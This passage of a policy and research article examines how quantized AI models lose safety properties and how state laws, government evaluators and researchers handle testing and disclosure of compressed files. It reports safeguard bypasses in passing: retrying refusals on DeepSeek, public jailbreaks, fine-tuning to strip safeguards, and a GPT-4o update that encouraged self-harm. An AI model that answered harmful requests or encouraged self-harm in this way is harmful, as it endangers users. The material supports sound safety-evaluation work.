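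The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers have to report on modified versions too, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have no stated criterion.

A developer could reasonably argue that rounding is not a substantial modification because it uses almost no computing power and leaves capability nearly unchanged. The law's examples of material modifications, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are both kinds of training, which suggests that quantization-aware training (QAT) is more likely to count than plain rounding. However, those examples concern the compute threshold, not the duty to report.

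The case for treating a compressed copy as a substantial modification depends on why the developer considers the original model safe. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control. If the developer found that the original couldn't do these things, the result will probably hold for a 4-bit copy. But if the original could give expert help with a biological weapon and the developer is relying on refusals to prevent it, a copy that refuses less often has lost part of that protection. The developer should treat such a copy as a substantial modification, however little compute the compression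 used.

Even when a developer reports on a compressed version, it doesn't have to state the precision it tested at. Ferrara raises this problem for both SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break the law by claiming that a compressed frontier model is as safe as the original. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never tested the compressed version might rely on that exemption, but published evidence that quantization can weaken refusals makes the claim harder to defend as reasonable. The ban wouldn't cover a false claim about self-harm advice, for example, because that falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

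Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to consider what "substantially modified" means.

### The distillation clause New York removed

New York's legislature originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined frontier models as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also included models made by "knowledge distillation" from one of those, if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

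The $5 million condition would have excluded many small models. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours. Meta used 370,000 hours to train Llama 3.2 1B, which would have cost about $740,000. Based on the Commission's compute estimate for what is very probably the same model, 2.5 million hours provides about $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is enough to train a student with roughly 50 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The bill would therefore have covered some students trained with less than a twentieth of the compute needed to qualify as a frontier model directly.

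The definition of distillation was less clear. It covered any supervised learning technique using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A company could have argued that its small model was too weak to count as similar. The definition might also have covered QAT that uses the original model's output probabilities as targets, as Google's does, but only if a 4-bit copy with the same number of weights counts as "smaller". The cost condition would usually have excluded such models anyway. For example, Meta's 1,300 GPU hours for the 1B QLoRA model would have cost about $2,600.

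The original bill also required developers to keep records of their tests and results, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. A record that left out the model's precision would arguably have failed this requirement, since another tester wouldn't know which file to use. But the bill didn't require developers to publish these records.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it with one very close to California's law. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the governor signed it on 27 March 2026. The new article omits the distillation clause, the requirement for repeatable test records, and the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the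 maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The new version doesn't define "substantially modified" either, but it requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide whether a model qualifies. They can face penalties if they break their own framework. If a company writes that every change of precision needs a new report, the state can hold it to that, which gives the company a reason not to write it.

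A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could close this gap without another law. It can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could require developers to name the format they tested and the formats they deploy. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What Illinois auditors would check

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers. California legislators also considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the plan, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

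Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028. Auditors check whether a developer has met its duties to write and follow a framework, publish reports and avoid misleading statements. They can see unredacted documents and anything else they reasonably need. They must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

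The auditors don't have to test the model or check which file the developer tested, but they could still find a problem with a compressed version. For example, a developer's framework might require a new assessment whenever refusals drop by more than 2 points. If the developer released a 4-bit version without measuring refusals, an auditor could report that the developer had failed to follow the framework. If the framework didn't mention compression, the auditor might not report the same release.

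Here is how the laws compare on the points that matter most for compressed models:

| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | No special rule | Covered if the teacher is a frontier model and training cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| New report on a modified version | If "substantially modified" | No separate rule | If "substantially modified" | If "substantially modified" |
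| Information about tests | Published summary | Private records detailed enough to repeat the tests | Published summary | Published summary, machine-readable |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

None of the four texts mentions quantization or numerical precision in its definitions or reporting duties. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". A field for the format in which the model was tested would be easy to add to these summaries, but developers can currently omit this information.

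### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a separate, voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October Lawfare article. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has to provide the model in the format it plans to sell, or whether a later compressed version would need another review.

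### The version CAISI chose for GLM-5.2

CAISI has published one detailed account of choosing between formats, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, available at 16 bits and in FP8, an 8-bit format. The evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the FP8 version on their own cloud servers. They chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to use it for its own customers.

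Evaluators usually test the original model, and users have to decide whether the results apply to compressed copies. Here the government tested the compressed file, so anyone who downloads the 16-bit original has to decide whether the results apply to it. They probably do, since Kaya found no significant shift from 8-bit rounding alone. The results are weaker evidence about the 4-bit copies that volunteers make.

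CAISI checked for faults in its setup and damage from quantization by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This would catch a badly broken file but could easily miss a small loss of accuracy. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost 4 points either way. Both tests measure only capability, and CAISI doesn't report whether the 16-bit version refuses harmful requests at the same rate.

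The safeguard results themselves are useful because they come from the FP8 file:

- **Malicious hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single questions, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Building exploits as an agent.** It never refused in ten longer tasks, which had no openly malicious framing.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** It answered fewer than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones.

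Running the 16-bit version on the same 30 hacking requests would have given CAISI little evidence on whether the two formats refuse equally often. Under Singh's formula, the smallest equivalence margin a test of that size could support is about 14 points, assuming 10% churn. CAISI would need a much larger set to support a narrower margin.

CAISI also warns that results might differ on Z.ai's own service or another company's, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, to match what people get when they run the weights themselves. It notes that these people can also remove the model's refusals, so its results measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

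### Other government tests of open models

CAISI also ran the weights itself in its first evaluation of DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 this way rather than through vendors' services. Readers still need to know which format CAISI ran.

Four later publications give less detail about the tested file than the GLM-5.2 report does:

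| Evaluation | Where the model ran | Precision stated | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | No | Political censorship only |
| CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cloud servers with H200 and B200 chips | No | Not tested |
| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 | Not stated | No | Whether it attempted hacking tasks |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not on the developers' own services | No | Refusals during hacking tasks |

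None of the four gives results at more than one precision. In its page on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI refers readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the method.

The omission is less serious for the Kimi and DeepSeek models, because their developers trained them for 4-bit weights and a tester would normally run the published files. But a host can convert those files to another format, as people have already done with Kimi K3. CAISI could remove this uncertainty by adding one line that names the file it tested. It lists the chips, sampling settings and token budgets for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it evidently considers such details worth publishing. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup.

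AISI's article does not specify which of GLM-5.2's two official formats, 16-bit or FP8, it tested. AISI gave the model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI reached the same conclusion about the FP8 version using different tests. If AISI tested the 16-bit version, the agreement is modest evidence that 8-bit rounding had little effect on the model's hacking ability, but if it also tested FP8, the agreement is no evidence about the effect of rounding.

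AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't try to optimise their performance. Running heavily compressed copies would add to that underestimate, though 8-bit copies would add little. AISI uses these results to estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and readers can't check how much of that gap might come from compression.

In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused short hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering a compiled program. The testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. A refusal that disappears on a second attempt was a close decision, and rounding is most likely to reverse close decisions. Testers comparing two formats on such tasks should therefore run each prompt several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of compression.

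Two government scores for GLM-5.2 show that small differences can be hard to interpret without full details. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI reported 21.4%, give or take 0.9. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for the same model in a comparison with Kimi K3. Chance or different test settings could easily explain the difference, and nothing suggests that the format changed. But readers can't rule out a format change, because only the first document specifies the format.

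### Models the evaluators can't download

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They limited their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had trained K3 with the 4-bit rounding in place, so the institutes probably tested a model very close to the one that people later downloaded, but they don't state this. A company that trained at 16 bits could give evaluators one version and publish another.

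Closed models always have this problem. CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 comparison through cloud services, so the companies controlled the precision. For the capability tests, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the external filters switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used the public configurations, including any filters the companies provide. Testing the public configurations is the right way to measure what users encounter, but CAISI doesn't report the models' precision for either set of tests.

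CAISI is better placed than most outsiders to ask which format a supplier runs. According to NIST, it has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through the USAi programme. A buyer can require the supplier to name the format in which it will run the model and to give notice of changes. Such terms would give federal agencies information that none of the state laws requires developers to publish.

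## Proposals to test the compressed version before release

A federal agency can specify a model's format in a contract, but most people who download a model have no contract with its developer. Several researchers have therefore proposed changes to what developers routinely test and publish. The proposals range in effort from adding a sentence to the model card to running a set of safety tests on every compressed file.

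### Five proposals

Ferrara makes three recommendations:

1. Evaluations should record the precision and configuration of the model tested.
2. Developers should retest compressed models for bias in open-ended answers, as well as on refusals and multiple-choice questions.
3. Any test suite used for something like certification should include long open-ended answers in more than one language.

Ferrara opposes requiring one particular fix, because letting a model reason before it answers roughly halved the bias in some model families and made no difference in others.

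"Configuration" has to include the software that runs the model as well as the model file. That software can determine whether the arithmetic is done at 16 bits or 4, so identical files can behave differently. Ferrara recorded this setting for every run of the QuantiBias test, and developers could also report it in model cards.

QuantiBias consists of 320 prompts: 40 in English and their translations into seven other languages. Each model answers them both with and without reasoning. A compressed file passes if stereotyped answers don't become more common as precision falls, while refusals and multiple-choice results stay flat. This rule needs a margin, because a copy exactly as biased as the original would score higher about half the time. At a rate of 24%, 320 answers give a 95% confidence interval of almost 5 points either way.

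In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar recommends testing quality and safety in parallel, so that developers test refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias directly even when the quality score is good. The full set of checks rejected 9 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files, but none of the 16 files at roughly 5 bits or more. This suggests testing AWQ and GPTQ files first, though Kadadekar doesn't give the less compressed formats blanket approval.

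Singh proposes a five-line standard for anyone who claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. Compare the number of questions used with the number required.
5. Release the result for every question.

Singh applies this five-line report to two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 1,000 school mathematics problems. An ordinary report would give only their scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The five lines also show that 17.7% of answers changed between right and wrong, and that a 2-point margin would need 2,730 problems. All of this came from the same test run, so the fuller report required almost nothing extra.

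The standard is designed for accuracy tests. The last line needs to change for refusal tests, because publishing every reply to a harmful request would spread harmful text. A developer could instead publish only whether the model refused each prompt.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to combine model cards, acceptable use policies and licences. Its survey covered the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which 498 had a model card, 376 had some safety information and 106 had a use policy. The figure of 376 is probably too high, because the paper's list of safety keywords includes words as general as "availability".

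A proposed "safety card" template limits each card's results to one specific release. Someone who modifies the model may refer to the original's card but not copy it verbatim, and must repeat the safety evaluation after significant changes. The template names distillation and model merging as changes that require a new evaluation, but not quantization, and it has no field for numerical precision. A developer could therefore argue that quantization isn't a significant change, but adding it to the list would settle the question.

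The use policy and licence would help less with compressed files. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that includes a use policy and obliges anyone who changes a model to disclose this in its card. These terms govern what people do with a model, so complying with them wouldn't reveal that a 4-bit copy refuses less often. The terms can also disappear when people reuse a model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes such restrictions as voluntary metadata that people must restate with each reuse.

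*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, requires developers to disclose whether they tested the released version. Their reports must identify the versions tested and label any that are identical to the one deployed. To get full credit, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the deployed version's, though a brief description is enough.

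STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't apply to ordinary refusal tests. It also refers to a single deployed version. A developer that releases a model in five versions could correctly label the 16-bit one as tested and released, and leave out the other four. The standard would work much better for compressed models if it required a label for each released version.

### What Google would have had to add for Gemma 4

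Google's card for the Gemma 4 QAT files reprints the safety paragraph from the ordinary card. Each proposal would have required something more:

| Proposal | What the QAT release would have needed |
|---|---|
| Ferrara | The format and software behind "minimal policy violations", plus tests of open-ended answers in several languages |
| Kadadekar | Refusal, jailbreak, truthfulness and bias results for the compressed versions, however good their quality |
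| Singh | A margin for the claim of similar quality, with churn, sample size and individual results |
| Chae and colleagues | A safety card of its own instead of a copied paragraph, and new tests if the extra training counts as distillation or a significant change |
| McCaslin and colleagues | For any chemical or biological benchmark, a label for the version tested and an estimate of how the released one differs |

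A fair comparison would cover the seven distinct compressed versions and the five originals. Running all of QuantiBias on these twelve models, with reasoning on and off, would produce 7,680 answers. Google could manage that many because automated judges can score them.

The last three proposals require only disclosure, so Google could have met them by publishing a poor result. Ferrara's test and Kadadekar's checks also set criteria that a file can fail.

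### Files that didn't work at all

Some publishers don't document even a basic test of whether a compressed file works. Patodiya examined the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The library is Ollama's own, so the model developers didn't necessarily make the conversions in it.

Patodiya tested all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines, each an instruction-tuned model that could write code and was no larger than 8 GB. He first ran every file on 15 short programming tasks. He then ran the files that did much worse than higher-precision versions of the same model on all 164 tasks of a standard benchmark. Seven files, or 2.3%, solved fewer than a tenth of the tasks, and six of the seven solved none. All seven were among the 48 low-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, a failure rate of 14.6% for that group.

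When Patodiya asked the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for a function that returns the length of a text, it produced unrelated words until it reached the length limit. Anyone who tried the file would have noticed the problem, but Ollama's pages had no warning, and five of the broken files were still available, unchanged, two months later.

A checksum wouldn't have caught the problem, because the five files that Patodiya rebuilt were exactly what the conversion method produces. Using calibration data raised the 2-bit Qwen file's score from 0 to at least 106 of 164 tasks. The same method worked without calibration data on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, so a publisher can't approve a method on one model and assume it will work on others.

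Patodiya recommends that libraries screen every low-bit file before publishing it, then recalibrate or withhold any that fail. The screen takes a median of 30 seconds of generation per file. It could also include harmful requests, but 15 prompts would catch only a near-total collapse in refusals. If a model's refusal rate fell from 95% to 80%, it would refuse about two fewer requests out of 15, which could easily be chance.

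These failures show that a public library can distribute a file for months without anyone there noticing that it produces nonsense. A moderate fall in refusals would be much harder to notice. The failures concern programming, however, and don't show that any file became less safe.

### Too many versions to test

No developer could test every compressed copy of its models; Xu, Ye and colleagues audited more than 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face. The proposals are therefore practical only if each publisher is responsible for testing its own files. Google would test the seven compressed versions of Gemma 4 that it publishes, and a distributor such as Ollama would screen the files in its library.

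A developer that publishes twenty versions could start by testing the most popular ones and those at 4 bits or below. It shouldn't assume that if the lowest-precision version passes, the others would too, because different 4-bit methods have had quite different effects on refusals. It should label the versions it hasn't tested "not tested for safety".

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Small losses in an open model's safeguards might seem unimportant when people can remove them altogether. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

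This is a good objection when the concern is a determined attacker, who can download one of those modified models and gains almost nothing from a 4-bit file that refuses slightly less often.

Accidental loss of safeguards affects people who never tried to remove them, such as a teenager who asks a phone assistant about self-harm, or a small company that chose the 4-bit file because the developer called it equivalent. If the original model answers 5% of harmful requests and the 4-bit copy answers 8%, the copy gives 3,000 more harmful replies per 100,000 such requests. Unlike an attacker who removed the safeguards, the company doesn't know about the loss, so it has no reason to add a filter.

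The objection doesn't apply to a model behind a service either, since its users can't alter the weights.

Casper and colleagues also give a reason to test before release, which is that a developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

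### Choice of precision, and cost

A developer that publishes a 4-bit file and recommends it for phones has chosen the precision for many users and hosting companies. Others often choose it themselves, so the developer can't know how its model will run in every case. Hosts that convert the model again should test their own version. The developer can help by publishing its test prompts, or sharing the sensitive ones privately, along with the original model's result on each.

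Settings can matter as much as the file itself. Patodiya found that two community files solved 5 and 6 of the 15 programming tasks because they lacked a chat template, the format that marks the user's and model's turns. With the right template, they solved 13 and 15. A developer's test can't cover a mistake like this, which is a good reason for the model card to name the template and software used in the test.

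The remaining worry is that compulsory testing would discourage official releases and leave users with unofficial copies. Chae and colleagues discuss the more general objection that mandatory disclosure burdens companies and often fails to inform people. They reply that model cards serve technically capable readers and that weak voluntary disclosure may invite stricter rules. The first reply is less convincing for compressed models, since many people who run a 4-bit model on a laptop are amateurs.

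Losing official quantized files would do some harm. Qwen's own 2-bit and 3-bit versions of its 3-billion-parameter coding model solved 102 and 125 of the 164 tasks, while the Ollama library's versions at those levels solved none. Unofficial versions are not always worse, though, since a volunteer's calibrated 2-bit version solved 104.

A refusal test needs little computing time, so delay probably deters developers more than cost does. Google released the compressed (QAT) version of Gemma 4 12B only a couple of days after the original, so a month of testing would have delayed it, but a day of testing probably wouldn't have.

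A developer may worry more about having to publish a bad result. None of these proposals includes evidence on how many official releases this worry would prevent. Requiring disclosure without a pass mark would reduce the risk of losing releases, because a developer could still release a compressed model that refuses less often than the original, as long as it disclosed this.

### A minimum test for three precisions

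Take a developer with a 16-bit chat model of a few billion weights that also publishes 8-bit and 4-bit files made by plain rounding. It has already tested the original for dangerous capabilities, prevented refusals from lowering the scores, and found the model well below its danger thresholds. A reasonable minimum would be:

| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Full test | Inherit | Inherit | None |
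| Short tasks to check that the file works | 15 | 15 | 15 | None |
| Plain harmful requests | 600 | 600 | 600 | 2 points |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 250 | 250 | 250 | 5 points |
| Jailbreak prompts | 450 | Inherit | 450 | 5 points |
| Open-ended questions in eight languages | 320 | Inherit | 320 | 5 points |
| Responses, apart from the dangerous-capability tests | 1,635 | 865 | 1,635 | |

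That makes 4,135 responses. At the speeds in Kadadekar's study, generating and judging them would take five to seven hours of GPU time for a small model.

The developer can reuse the original's dangerous-capability results for both copies because rounding adds no knowledge and the original is well below the thresholds. If the original were close to a threshold, the developer should test the copies too. The developer can also reuse the jailbreak and open-ended results for the 8-bit file because Kaya found no significant shift from plain 8-bit rounding. The support is weaker for the open-ended results because Kaya didn't test open-ended questions.

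None of this applies to a file made with quantization-aware training (QAT), because extra training has weakened models' refusals even at 8 bits. Such a file needs every safeguard test and a short repeat of the biology and hacking tests.

The 600 plain requests are enough to test for a 2-point margin if no more than about 3.9% of outcomes change after compression, which is slightly more than Kaya observed. Testing jailbreaks to the same margin would take too many prompts. A 5-point margin is easier to accept for jailbreaks because models already answer many of them. If the original model answers 45%, a 5-point increase means one-ninth more harmful replies.

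The 320 open-ended questions may be too few, because they support a 5-point margin only if no more than 13% of outcomes change. If the copy's answers were unrelated to the original's and both models produced stereotypes 24% of the time, the test would need about 900 questions. If 320 questions prove too few, the developer should publish the interval and not claim equivalence.

The developer should test all three files with the same software, chat template and grader. Singh found that an unchanged model's mathematics score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the software's method of extracting answers changed. The developer should also have people read the pairs of replies where the outcome changed, probably about 120 pairs for the 4-bit file's three refusal tests.

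Suppose the original refuses 570 of the 600 plain requests and the 4-bit copy refuses 566. Only the original refuses 12 of them, and only the copy refuses 8. The 90% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate is approximately

$$-\frac{4}{600} \pm 1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{20}}{600}$$

or −1.9 to +0.6 points. The copy passes, because even the lower end is within the 2-point margin.

The plan has six such comparisons, two for the 8-bit file and four for the 4-bit one. Each has roughly an 80% chance of passing if nothing has changed, so the developer should expect about one inconclusive result. The developer can prepare a second batch of prompts in advance and use a slightly stricter test to account for testing twice. If the copy is clearly worse than the original by more than the margin, the developer can try another 4-bit method or publish the file with a warning.

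**What the card should say.** For the 4-bit file, the main entry could read:

> The compressed file was tested as published. It refused 94.3% of 600 harmful requests, compared with 95.0% for the 16-bit file. The difference was −0.7 points (90% interval −1.9 to +0.6), the margin was 2 points, and the outcome changed on 20 requests. The biology and hacking results come from the 16-bit file, and those tests were not repeated on the compressed file.

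The card should give the other three safeguard results in the same form and list the languages used. It should also name the software and chat template, and give the file's measured bits per weight and its hash, a short code computed from its contents. Users can check the hash to confirm that they have the tested file. But the hash also changes if someone edits only the description stored in the file, so a different hash doesn't prove that the weights differ. Anyone who compresses the model further can rerun the prompts, but should write a new entry for the new file.
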